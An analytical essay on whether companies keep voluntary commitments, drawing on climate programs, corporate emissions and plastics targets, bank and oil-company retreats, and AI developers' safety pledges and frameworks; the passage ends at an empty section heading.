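Share prices give an indirect estimate of what a promise will cost a company. If investors expect the company to spend more on the promise than it gains, its share price should fall when they hear about it. Researchers compare the price change on the days around the announcement with the change they would expect given the market's movement. If the market rises by 0.5 percent and a company that normally follows it falls by 0.5 percent, the company has an abnormal return of −1 percent.

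Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, found an average abnormal return of −1.0 percent when companies announced they were joining Climate Leaders. When members later announced a specific goal, their shares fell by a further 1.1 percent on average. Share prices showed no clear change when companies joined Ceres, whose environmental principles were broader and vaguer. Investors may have found it hard to estimate what those principles would cost.

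These results suggest that investors took the promises seriously. They would have had little reason to sell if they had expected members to collect the publicity and do nothing. The second fall is especially informative because investors already knew that the company was a member and were reacting to the goal.

But the falls seem too large to reflect only the cost of cutting emissions. According to The Dartmouth's *Eco-friendly companies face financial decline* (2008), which reported on an early version of the study, 46 companies lost a total of $16 billion in market value after joining, or about $350 million each. If a company pays $10 to avoid a ton of emissions and investors discount future costs at 5 percent a year, a loss of $350 million corresponds to cutting 1.75 million tons every year, forever. Climate Leaders' members included Staples and Bank of America, which probably had far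 fewer tons than that to cut.

Investors may instead have treated joining as a sign of how managers would spend money in general. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found that share prices fell more at companies where shareholders had weaker rights. Companies were also more likely to join if their shareholders had weaker rights or had filed resolutions about climate change. A manager who joins to satisfy activists, or because shareholders can't stop him, might approve other unprofitable projects too.

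The price falls also contrast with the evidence on 33/50, where membership seemed to raise investors' expectations of long-run profit. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn point to the legal difference. The federal government didn't yet regulate most greenhouse gases, so cutting them early avoided less legal risk than cutting toxic releases, which means d·M in the keeping condition was smaller. Consistent with this explanation, they found in an earlier draft that prices fell less in carbon-intensive industries, where regulation was more likely.

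A later study, by Ilić and Mollet (2022), supports the same point. They used the same method on companies that joined the Chicago Climate Exchange, a voluntary market for emissions permits, and found no measurable reaction. They suggest that investors at the time already expected a mandatory carbon market. If so, a company would have seemed to give up little by promising to cut its emissions, since it would have to cut them anyway.

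### Climate VISION and conditional promises

In February 2003 the Department of Energy (DOE) introduced Climate VISION, in which trade associations set goals for their members. By November 2005 the program covered 14 industries, plus the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. DOE estimated that the companies involved produced over 40 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions. All 14 industries set a numerical goal, and nine stated that meeting it would depend on government help.

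The American Chemistry Council wrote that doing its share would be "difficult, if not impossible" unless the government removed barriers and offered incentives such as tax breaks. The American Petroleum Institute asked the administration to "aggressively work to eliminate any potential regulatory barriers." The railroads' association said its efforts depended on continued funding from the Department of Energy for a joint project on fuel efficiency.

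These conditions are only weak evidence that the industries expected the promises to be expensive. A group that expected its cuts to pay for themselves wouldn't need a tax break. But an association exists partly to lobby for tax breaks and lighter regulation, so it might ask for them whatever its promise cost.

Some of the conditions are more credible than others. The petroleum group gave a specific reason: stricter rules for gasoline and diesel would make refineries use more energy. The chemical industry's plea is harder to accept. It had promised to cut emissions per unit of output by 18 percent between 1990 and 2012, and by its own account it had achieved 12 percent by about 2000. To meet the target, it had to improve by well under 1 percent a year from then on. Emissions per dollar across the American economy had been falling by 1.9 percent a year, although some of that came from the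 growth of service industries, which a chemical company can't copy.

Other goals were also modest. The cement industry promised a 10 percent cut per ton between 1990 and 2020, or about a third of a percent a year. The railroads were more ambitious, at about 2 percent a year, and magnesium producers promised to stop emitting one potent greenhouse gas by 2010. But DOE didn't require associations to set a new goal to join. The semiconductor industry joined with a goal it had set in 1999 under an EPA program.

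Conditions also make a promise hard to break, because the industry can miss its goal and still say it kept its word if Congress doesn't pass the tax break. The program's industry-wide goals protected companies further, since each could rely on the others' efforts.

DOE did little to close these gaps. GAO had asked it to track each association's progress and to write down what would happen to those that fell behind. DOE found individual tracking too difficult and measured only the associations' collective progress. It refused to publish a policy on consequences, saying this might make recruiting harder. DOE may well have been right, because a threat to remove laggards matters most to companies that think they might fall behind, those with costly cuts ahead.

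### Performance Track

Of these programs, Performance Track has the clearest record of missed goals. EPA launched it in 2000 to recognize individual facilities, such as factories and research sites, that did more than the law required. Each member needed a good compliance record and a system for managing its environmental effects, and chose two to four goals to meet over three years. In return, it got publicity, a low priority for routine federal inspections and, in some states, lighter paperwork.

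The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) examined a random sample of 40 members. Thirty had completed a three-year cycle, and only two had met all their goals.

The 30 facilities met about half of their 118 goals, so this result is less of a failure than it sounds. If every facility had four goals and an even chance of meeting each one, the chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 16, and about two of the 30 facilities would do so. That is roughly the actual result, which therefore gives no sign of a small group of reliable facilities and a larger group that ignored its promises.

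EPA replied that these were "stretch" goals and that the environmental improvement mattered more than the percentage achieved. Its staff had encouraged facilities to choose goals they might not reach. On average, the 40 facilities had improved by 16 percent on the measures they chose, although five had got worse. Under EPA's rules, missing a goal was no reason to remove a member. A facility could lose its place for making no progress at all, but falling short otherwise had almost no consequences.

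Members mostly chose goals that could save them money. Of the 245 commitments in the sample, 142 concerned energy, water, non-hazardous waste or hazardous waste, all of which facilities pay to buy or get rid of. Only five dealt with toxic air pollution. The facilities missed about half of their goals even though many of the goals offered them some benefit, which counts somewhat against the idea that firms keep promises whenever doing so is cheap. The last cuts needed to meet a goal may still have been expensive, because stretch goals are designed to go beyond the easy savings.

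EPA's own review found a similar failure rate. Across seven kinds of commitment, on energy, water, solvent fumes, and hazardous and non-hazardous materials and waste, an average of 46 percent of the facilities that made a commitment missed it. Yet members whose term ended in 2005 together achieved 105 percent of the energy savings they had promised and 135 percent of the promised cut in hazardous waste. This can happen when a few large facilities account for most of the total. If ten facilities each promise to cut 10 tons, and one cuts 70 while the other nine cut 4 each, the group achieves 106 percent of its promised cut even though nine facilities miss their goals.

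Members cut their use of hazardous materials by about 40 percent on average, but their energy use by only about 8 percent. EPA also set yearly targets for the whole program, based on what members had promised. The table shows the reduction members achieved as a share of each target.

| Target | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | 88% | 189% |
| Energy use | Use rose | 61% |
| Solid waste | Waste rose | 16% |
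| Air emissions | 128% | 70% |
| Discharges to water | 77% | 169% |
| Materials use | Use rose | 124% |

Energy and solid waste were the only two targets that members missed in both years. It is unclear whether they missed them because those cuts cost more, since energy use and waste also rise when a factory makes more. The inspectors deliberately used actual quantities and adjusted for production only where a facility had written its goal that way, so some of the facilities that failed may have become more efficient while growing.

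The sample could also make the program look better than it was, because the inspectors drew it from current members. By January 2007, 588 facilities had belonged to the program, and 171 of them, or 29 percent, had left. Of these, 62 hadn't applied to renew and 48 had withdrawn early, some because they saw too little value in membership. EPA had refused to renew 16 and asked 45 to leave, either because they hadn't sent in reports or because their management systems fell short. A facility that was about to miss its goals could easily leave, though there is no record of how many left for that reason.

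Most members in the sample had better compliance records and lower toxic releases than their industry's average, but this doesn't show that the program improved their performance. The Inspector General cites research by Coglianese and Nash, who found that the prospect of membership didn't necessarily motivate facilities to do better and that members stood out mainly for wanting recognition. EPA ended the program in 2009.

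### Comparison-group studies of earlier climate programs

Economists have compared members with outsiders in three climate programs of the 1990s, when companies had even more freedom to decide what to promise. In Climate Wise, which ran from 1993 to 2000, industrial companies estimated their emissions, chose actions to reduce them and set a goal for 2000. Because companies chose whether to join, Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011), in *The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs*, used confidential census data to compare members with similar manufacturing plants outside the program. They compared spending on fuel and electricity because few plants reported their emissions. Climate Wise had no clear effect on fuel spending. Members' electricity costs may even have risen by 3 to 5 percent at first, but the difference disappeared after two years. Spending is an imperfect measure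 of emissions, because a plant that switched from coal to cleaner but more expensive gas would appear to have done worse.

The federal registry of voluntary emission reductions, known as 1605(b) after a section of the 1992 Energy Policy Act, had looser requirements. *Evaluating Voluntary Programs in the United States* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih 2007) notes that a company could report on its whole business or a single project, and could measure reductions against a past year or against its own estimate of what emissions would otherwise have been. For example, a power company that opened a coal unit emitting a million tons and saved 200,000 tons by improving an old turbine could truthfully report a reduction of 200,000 tons in a year when its emissions rose by 800,000. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Lyon and Kim 2011) found that participating electric utilities, as a group, reported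 reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions from utilities that stayed out fell. Results were slightly better for the manufacturers that Pizer and colleagues studied. Joining the registry seems to have lowered their electricity costs by 4 to 8 percent for at least three years, which might be because measuring energy use at all helped them reduce it.

Climate Challenge, an agreement between DOE and the electric power industry, began in 1994. Each utility chose what to promise, from a limit on total emissions to a list of projects. Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary Behavior by Electric Utilities*, found no sign that joining reduced a utility's carbon dioxide emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, also found no overall difference between members and non-members, but they found that utilities that joined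 early cut their emissions more than those that joined late. The early joiners had also been under more political pressure in their home states. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe the late joiners' cooperation as largely symbolic. By then the program had a reputation that newcomers could share without doing much. The early joiners might have made their cuts without the program, since they would still have faced the political pressure.

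These results are fairly typical. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary programs and found that members generally didn't outperform nonmembers, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). Darnall suggests that companies outside a program may have had more demanding goals of their own. If so, a company could adopt a weak program goal in place of a stronger private one.

### Whether costly goals lapsed or were never set

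Power companies in Climate Leaders were more likely than other members to have set an emissions goal. Of the ten that GAO lists as members, seven had set one by November 2005, compared with 31 of the other 64 members. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies with expensive cuts avoided setting goals, because power companies burn enormous amounts of coal and gas and usually have to replace a plant to make a large reduction.

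The goals they set were small, however. American Electric Power promised to cut its total emissions by 4 percent, Cinergy by 5 percent and Exelon by 8 percent. The median absolute goal among companies in other industries was 10 percent, excluding two that promised net zero. Green Mountain Energy, which sold renewable electricity, set the most ambitious goal of the power companies, also net zero. Its power plants emitted about 70,000 tons of carbon dioxide in 2000. American Electric Power's plants emitted 226 million tons, so its 4 percent cut was roughly 9 million tons, more than a hundred times what Green Mountain had to eliminate.

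This makes it difficult to sort promises by cost using the percentages alone. General Electric's goal of a 1 percent cut between 2004 and 2012 was the smallest on the list, but the company said when it announced the goal that its emissions would otherwise grow by 40 percent. If that forecast was accurate, the goal was one of the more demanding in the program. GE made the forecast itself, though, and a company that wants its promise to look ambitious has reason to forecast high.

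The records contain very few cases of companies dropping goals that were clearly expensive. Performance Track members missed many goals, but nobody recorded what meeting them would have cost, and EPA had told members that missing them was acceptable. In the climate programs, companies seem to have limited the cost of their goals mainly when they set them. They could choose a small percentage or a favorable base year, write the goal so that emissions could grow with output, make it conditional on a tax break, or delay setting one.

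The records give some support to the idea that firms avoid costly commitments, but firms seem to do this by not making them in the first place. The records can't show how firms treat costly commitments they have already made.

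## Corporate climate and plastics targets followed to their deadlines

When government auditors reviewed Climate Leaders, few of its goals had come due. Since then, a single database has collected emissions targets with fixed deadlines from more than a thousand companies, so researchers can look up what each company promised and what it reported at the deadline.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

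Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. The companies had reported their targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data for investors. Each target ran for more than three years and covered more than 80 percent of the emissions from either the company's own operations or the energy it bought. The average target was a 24 percent cut.

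Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61 percent) met their targets, 88 (8 percent) missed them, and 320 (31 percent) had targets that disappeared. A target counted as met if the company ever reported completing it, even before 2020, as missed if the company reported a 2020 result that fell short, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before then without completing it. Finnair's 2020 target, for example, was absent from the airline's financial statements when 2020 arrived. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline had by then set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

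Two of the coding rules probably make the record look better than it was. Jiang and colleagues left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, reasoning that events such as mergers probably explained most of these cases. They also counted a company as successful if it met one target, even if another disappeared.

The success rate depends heavily on how many of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared had met them. Jiang and colleagues could compare targets for total emissions with the companies' actual emissions in 2020, and found that 63 percent of these companies would have missed. If the same share of all 320 missed, about 202 companies missed their targets without saying so, more than twice as many as missed them openly.

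| Treatment of the 320 companies | Share of companies that met their targets |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% |
| Count 63% of them as misses | 72% |
| Count all of them as misses | 61% |

The middle row is a rough estimate, because nobody could check the per-unit targets in the same way. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them. Some companies had replaced their target with a more ambitious one for a later year.

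Cost seems to have mattered somewhat. In high-emission industries, where large cuts tend to be expensive, 56 percent of companies met their targets, compared with 70 percent in other industries. Most of the gap came from targets that disappeared. Only two energy companies openly missed a target, but about 39 percent had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector.

However, companies that missed their targets had not promised larger percentage cuts than companies that met them. This is weaker evidence against the common interpretation than it seems, because the size of a percentage cut is a poor measure of how much it costs the company.

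*Behind Schedule*, by Aldy, Bolton and colleagues, compared American companies' emissions with a straight line from the start of each pledge to its deadline. It found that 72 percent of the companies were behind, judged by their average pace over ten years. Utilities had some of the smallest shortfalls and information technology companies some of the largest, whereas technology companies were among the most likely to meet their targets in Jiang and colleagues' data. American utilities were closing coal plants in those years because gas had become cheap, so their cuts may have cost less than the sector's reputation suggests, which makes industry a crude proxy for cost.

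The 72 percent figure is also consistent with the much lower share of open misses in 2020. Most of the pledges that Aldy and colleagues studied weren't due yet, and a company that is behind can still catch up, revise its target or stop reporting on it.

### Press and investor reactions

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the miss in their reports. The media covered three of the misses, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, all of which had acknowledged them in their reports. The media do not appear to have covered the disappearance of any target.

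Share prices also showed no clear change when the results came out, and companies that missed their targets did not later face more shareholder proposals on the environment or get lower environmental ratings than companies that met them. Yet companies had gained better ratings and press coverage from announcing the targets years earlier.

In the keeping condition, the chance that a miss would be publicized (q) was tiny, but the loss from publicity (r) may not have been. Over about two weeks around the news stories, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by 4 to 6 percent relative to the market, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Suppose publicity about a miss costs a company 5 percent of its market value, and the chance of publicity is 3 in 88. The expected loss is then 0.17 percent, or $17 million for a company worth $10 billion. Avoiding that loss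 might justify replacing some boilers but not rebuilding a steel mill. Two companies are too few to establish the 5 percent figure, and other news may have moved their shares.

Companies can also lower q themselves by staying silent about a target. Every company whose miss made the news had admitted it, so admitting a miss raised the risk of being caught. This may explain why more targets disappeared in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer letting a target disappear to missing it openly. Companies that got more press coverage on greenhouse gases were more likely to meet their targets, which fits the theory, although such companies may differ in other ways.

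### Easy targets and high success rates

*The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) found that companies with harder carbon targets completed a higher percentage of them. We would expect the opposite if firms kept promises that take little money or effort and dropped more demanding ones.

*What drives companies' progress on their emission reduction targets?* (Bolay, Bjørn and colleagues, 2024) found that companies with more ambitious targets made less progress. The study covered 1,528 targets at 1,030 companies and defined ambition as the emissions cut promised per year. The exception was ambitious targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a group that checks targets against international climate goals. Companies progressed better on those than on other ambitious targets.

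Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Ioannou and colleagues looked at how much of a target a company had completed, while Bolay and colleagues also adjusted for the time remaining. Neither result shows how a target's difficulty affects a given company's progress. Hard targets could look effective because some companies set them when they already expect to make rapid progress, for example by closing their coal boilers, or useless because some companies set them for publicity and then ignore them.

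Bolay and colleagues also found that companies had already met nearly a fifth of the targets in the year they set them. On average, companies had made 32 percent of the promised cut by then. Some chose a base year long before the announcement, as members of 33/50 and Climate Leaders could, and some base years may have had unusually high emissions. The targets already met when set were also less ambitious, with a median cut of 1 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the whole sample.

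A high success rate may therefore mean that companies chose easy targets. The table shows two hypothetical companies that would each have cut emissions by 8 percent without a target.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promised cut | 5% | 30% |
| Actual cut | 8% | 24% |
| Target met? | Yes | No |
| Additional reduction | 0 points | 16 points |

If nine companies behave like A and one like B, the success rate is 90 percent, but all of the additional reduction comes from the one company that missed its target.

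The data are also unreliable. Companies report their own figures, and CDP doesn't systematically check them. Bolay and colleagues had to discard 1,206 of the 2,734 targets with complete data, mostly because companies had given inconsistent figures for their starting emissions.

### Whether met targets were additional

Following a target to its deadline can't show whether the company would have made the cuts without it. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that companies reduced their emissions further after making commitments, but this could be because companies that were already going to cut emissions were more likely to commit.

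Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, compared companies that adopted long-term net zero targets with companies that didn't. They found no clear evidence of large short-term cuts in emissions. Their estimates are consistent with gradual reductions but too imprecise to confirm them. Companies with targets improved on some demanding management practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios. The two groups became more alike in basic practices, such as disclosing emissions, because companies without targets adopted them too.

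Most of these targets fall due around 2050, so we can't tell from a small early effect whether companies will keep them, though it suggests that most of the targets have cost little so far.

### Recycled and reusable packaging

Companies are hard to compare because each faces different costs. A commitment on plastics allows a fairer test because the same companies made several promises, some much more expensive to keep than others.

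The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity that promotes recycling and reuse, launched the Global Commitment in 2018. According to the foundation's *The Global Commitment 2025*, the companies that adopted its 2025 targets account for 20 percent of the world's plastic packaging. They promised to use more recycled plastic, to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable, and to move from single-use packaging toward reuse where relevant.

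The companies made much more progress on recycled content than on reuse. According to the foundation's 2024 progress report, recycled plastic made up about 14 percent of their plastic packaging in 2023, up from about 5 percent in 2018 but below the collective 2025 target of 26 percent. Reusable packaging remained at a little over 1 percent. Packaging Dive reported that the companies were still short of their targets a year later.

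For most products, switching to recycled plastic costs less than switching to reusable packaging. If recycled plastic costs $300 a ton more than new plastic, making a 25-gram bottle entirely from it adds three-quarters of a cent to its cost. The company can usually keep its filling lines, trucks and stores as they are. Reusable bottles need a system for collecting and washing them, and their cost depends on how many come back. A bottle gets ten uses on average if customers return 90 percent of bottles each time, but only two if they return half, so the cost of the heavier bottle and the washing plant is spread over far fewer uses.

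Later decisions by individual companies also fit the cost explanation. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo both dropped their more expensive goal, for reusable packaging, and weakened their cheaper one, for recycled material. In 2022 Coca-Cola set a goal of selling a quarter of its drinks in reusable packaging by 2030. In December 2024 it dropped that goal and lowered its target for recycled material from 50 percent of its packaging by 2030 to between 35 and 40 percent by 2035. PepsiCo made similar changes in May 2025.

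But there are other plausible explanations:

- **Regulation.** The European Union required plastic drink bottles of the most common type to contain an average of 25 percent recycled plastic by 2025, and from 2022 Britain taxed plastic packaging with less than 30 percent. Companies had to use more recycled plastic in those markets whether or not they had signed anything, while laws on reuse were weaker and came later.
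- **Vague wording.** Companies had a number to meet for recycled content. The reuse promise only asked them to act "where relevant," so a company could do very little without clearly breaking it.
- **Missing infrastructure.** Globuc's *Ellen MacArthur Foundation shares progress and setbacks with its Global Commitment* lists flexible packaging, such as wrappers and pouches, and the lack of facilities to handle it as the main barriers to making all packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable. One company can't build a national collection system alone, and if it did, its competitors could free ride.
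- **New management.** Unilever had promised to halve its use of new plastic by 2025. In April 2024, under a chief executive who had started the previous July, it changed the promise to a 30 percent cut by 2026.

The infrastructure explanation overlaps with the cost explanation, because a company could in principle pay for the missing facilities. Regulation is a stronger alternative to the cost explanation, because it would produce the same pattern even if recycled and reusable packaging cost the same. Nobody has separated the effects of regulation and cost.

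The foundation writes that companies that signed up outperformed the market in nearly every area where it could compare them. This is useful evidence, though the difference may partly reflect which companies chose to join. The foundation also blames some of the shortfall on organizations that did not take part.

The commitment's next phase runs to 2030. *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion* (Wright, 2026) covers the foundation's first progress report on its new agenda. That report also closed the 2025 phase. According to *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction* (Rachal, 2026), the new phase emphasizes cutting the use of new plastic, encourages companies to set independent targets, and simplifies reporting in the hope that more will take part. Independent targets may be more realistic, but they also let each company avoid whatever it finds most expensive.

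### Banks and insurers

Banks and insurers began forming climate alliances in 2021, and two of the largest had closed by the end of 2025.

| Date | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance closed, after most large members had left in 2023 | Departing members cited antitrust risk |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | The six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Several said they would pursue their climate goals on their own |
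| February 2025 | Wells Fargo dropped its goals for the emissions it finances, for both 2030 and 2050 | Conditions outside its control, such as public policy, had not developed as needed |
| October 2025 | The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed | Members voted to end it after many large banks had left |

Political pressure best explains when the American banks left. Republican state officials had been investigating them over climate policies since 2022, and the first of the six left a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The cost of membership can't have changed much in that month. The value of staying, in the keeping condition, had probably become negative because membership attracted lawsuits and threatened the banks' business with some states. A firm in that position may drop even a promise that costs nothing to carry out.

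Membership seems to have required little of banks. In a 2024 working paper for the European Central Bank, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net zero commitments had not cut lending to high-emitting industries any more than other banks had. If so, most of the firms that left gave up a promise that had required little of them, contrary to the common reading.

Wells Fargo is better evidence that cost matters, since it gave up its targets as well as its membership. Meeting the targets would have meant turning away profitable clients or persuading them to pollute less. But the bank also faced political pressure over the targets, and it said it dropped them partly because governments hadn't adopted the policies its clients needed. These explanations are hard to separate with only one bank.

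British and Swiss banks stayed longer. HSBC left in July 2025, and Barclays and UBS followed in August. Barclays said the alliance no longer had enough members to be useful after most global banks had left. This explanation fits the club models, in which a label loses value when prominent members leave, though each of these banks also had American business to protect.

The insurers' antitrust explanation for leaving the alliance is plausible, but they may have left to avoid publishing emissions targets. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that it could pursue its goals more effectively alone than by taking on antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members raising similar concerns, and several more large insurers left within weeks. But members also had until the end of July to publish their first targets for the emissions of the businesses they insured.

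Some evidence favors the insurers' account. Munich Re, Allianz, AXA and Swiss Re all stayed, at the time, in a separate alliance that set climate targets for their investments. If they had simply wanted to escape climate commitments, they would probably have left both alliances. Coordinating on which customers to insure also carries more antitrust risk than coordinating on which shares to own. But turning away customers may have been more expensive than meeting the investment targets, so cost could also explain their choice.

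### Oil companies

In 2020 BP promised to produce 40 percent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, when it produced about 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day. In February 2023 it reduced the promised cut to 25 percent, as Aldy and colleagues describe. In February 2025 it abandoned that target and announced that it would produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It also raised spending on oil and gas and reduced planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year.

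This is one of the clearest examples of a company dropping an expensive promise. The difference between a 40 percent and a 25 percent cut is about 390,000 barrels a day, worth $1.4 billion a year for every $10 of profit per barrel. Oil and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which increased the profit the company would lose by leaving oil and gas in the ground.

New management explains only part of BP's retreat, because Bernard Looney, the chief executive who made the original promise, was also the first to weaken it. Murray Auchincloss, who abandoned the promised cut, took over after Looney resigned in 2023. Auchincloss said that BP had gone "too far, too fast" and that its faith in a quick energy transition had been misplaced. Low-carbon projects had disappointed, and BP had written down the value of its American offshore wind projects in 2023. Investors were also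 pressing for higher profits, and the activist fund Elliott had bought a large stake by early 2025. These pressures were all financial, so they are better seen as part of the cost explanation than as alternatives to it.

Investors did not visibly punish BP for weakening the target in 2023. Its shares rose, although Aldy and colleagues think this was probably because it announced very high profits at the same time.

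In March 2024 Shell dropped its goal of cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 45 percent by 2035, and loosened its 2030 goal from a 20 percent cut to a cut of 15 to 20 percent. It cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition and a decision to sell less electricity to households. But it did not change its target of halving emissions from its own operations between 2016 and 2030, and by the end of 2023 it had cut them by about 31 percent.

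Shell's operational emissions target, which it kept, was probably cheaper to meet than its carbon-intensity target. A company can reduce its operational emissions by burning off less waste gas or by selling a refinery. The sale counts toward the target even if the buyer runs the refinery as before and no emissions are prevented, just as selling an oil field would have counted toward BP's. To lower the carbon intensity of what it sells, Shell has to change its products, and success also depends on whether customers want electricity and biofuels, which Shell can't control. Both cost and control would lead a company to keep the operational target and drop the other.

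## Which safety commitments AI developers have kept

BP's and Shell's targets had numbers and dates. Few of AI developers' safety commitments have either, so it is harder to tell whether a company has kept one. Most are promises to follow a procedure, such as testing a model before release, or promises about what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

### Sorting the commitments by cost

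Nobody seems to have published estimates of what these commitments cost, so anyone ranking them by cost has to infer it from what each one requires the company to do.

| What keeping the promise takes | Examples | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a document | A safety framework, a report on what a model can do | Some staff time |
| Staff and computing time | Tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft, safety research | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
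| Delaying a product | Holding back a model until its safeguards are ready | The sales the model would have brought in meanwhile |
| Giving up a lead | Stopping training while rivals continue | Possibly the company's place in the market |

In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That figure is only an expectation, and some of the money may buy things that Anthropic would have wanted anyway.

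If a developer sold $50 billion of AI services a year and expected a new model to raise its sales by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost it about $400 million in sales, or two years of Anthropic's planned spending on evaluators. It would lose more if customers switched to a rival during the delay and didn't come back.

The ranking is rough. A published test report takes little work but can be expensive if customers or regulators dislike the results. As with pollution, only the cost that the commitment adds counts. A developer would protect its models from theft even without a commitment, because they are among its most valuable assets.

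### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent.

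| Indicator | Companies that earned the point (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Reports what its model should not be used for | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares safety information with government | 2 |
| Tests its model for every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Some of the evidence fits the common view that companies are more likely to keep commitments that cost less. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which costs little and also works as advertising. Testing for every named risk, from biological weapons to cyberattacks, takes specialists and computing time, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had done it.

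Cost doesn't explain some of the other scores. Helping citizens understand AI needn't cost much, yet no company earned the point for it. Companies had also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems. Such programs are cheap by these companies' standards and work only if people know about them, but eight companies showed no sign of one that covered AI. Vague wording may partly explain this, since the White House didn't specify how much was enough.

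The lowest score was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the text, but only 17 percent is consistent with their other figures. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. If the other two earned one each, the total is 8 points, or 17 percent. Even if they earned two each, the total would be 10 points, or 21 percent, still below 22.9 percent.

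A company can score low on security without having neglected it, because Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, and describing defenses in detail may help attackers. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, without publishing the results. Anyone scoring DeepSeek's public documents would conclude that it had run no such tests.

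A low score for protecting model weights could therefore reflect either the expense of protecting them or how little reason companies have to publicize that work. Scores for sharing information with government are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point because they had signed agreements that let a federal institute test their models, but another company might have briefed officials privately without disclosing it. Some low scores are also unfair because a few of the 16 companies mostly build on other firms' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

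Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, scored an average of 74 percent, and other companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, but six of the seven July signatories are the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average of 45 percent, so signing early doesn't seem to have mattered much by itself. The six Forum members are among the largest or best-funded developers, with more staff to do safety work and write about it.

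The study can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. Companies were already testing their models and paying people to find flaws before July 2023, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the signers with developers that hadn't signed.

### Publishing safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A few others joined later. The companies also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early survey by the evaluation group METR, found only three developers with detailed frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

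The deadline seems to have worked, since seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, released their first framework in February 2025. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Not every signatory did so, even though the promise required little of them. xAI released only a draft in February and said it would revise it within three months, but did not publish the finished version until August.

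Companies have been late with other inexpensive documents too. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information about three weeks later. It said it waited because the release was experimental. Writing the document can't have been a serious expense for Google. The timing may have been the harder part, since a company that must publish its test results on launch day has to finish the tests first and may have to delay the product to do so.

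A company can also publish a framework without committing itself to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, the most expensive step. The scores measure only the documents, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

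### How the frameworks changed

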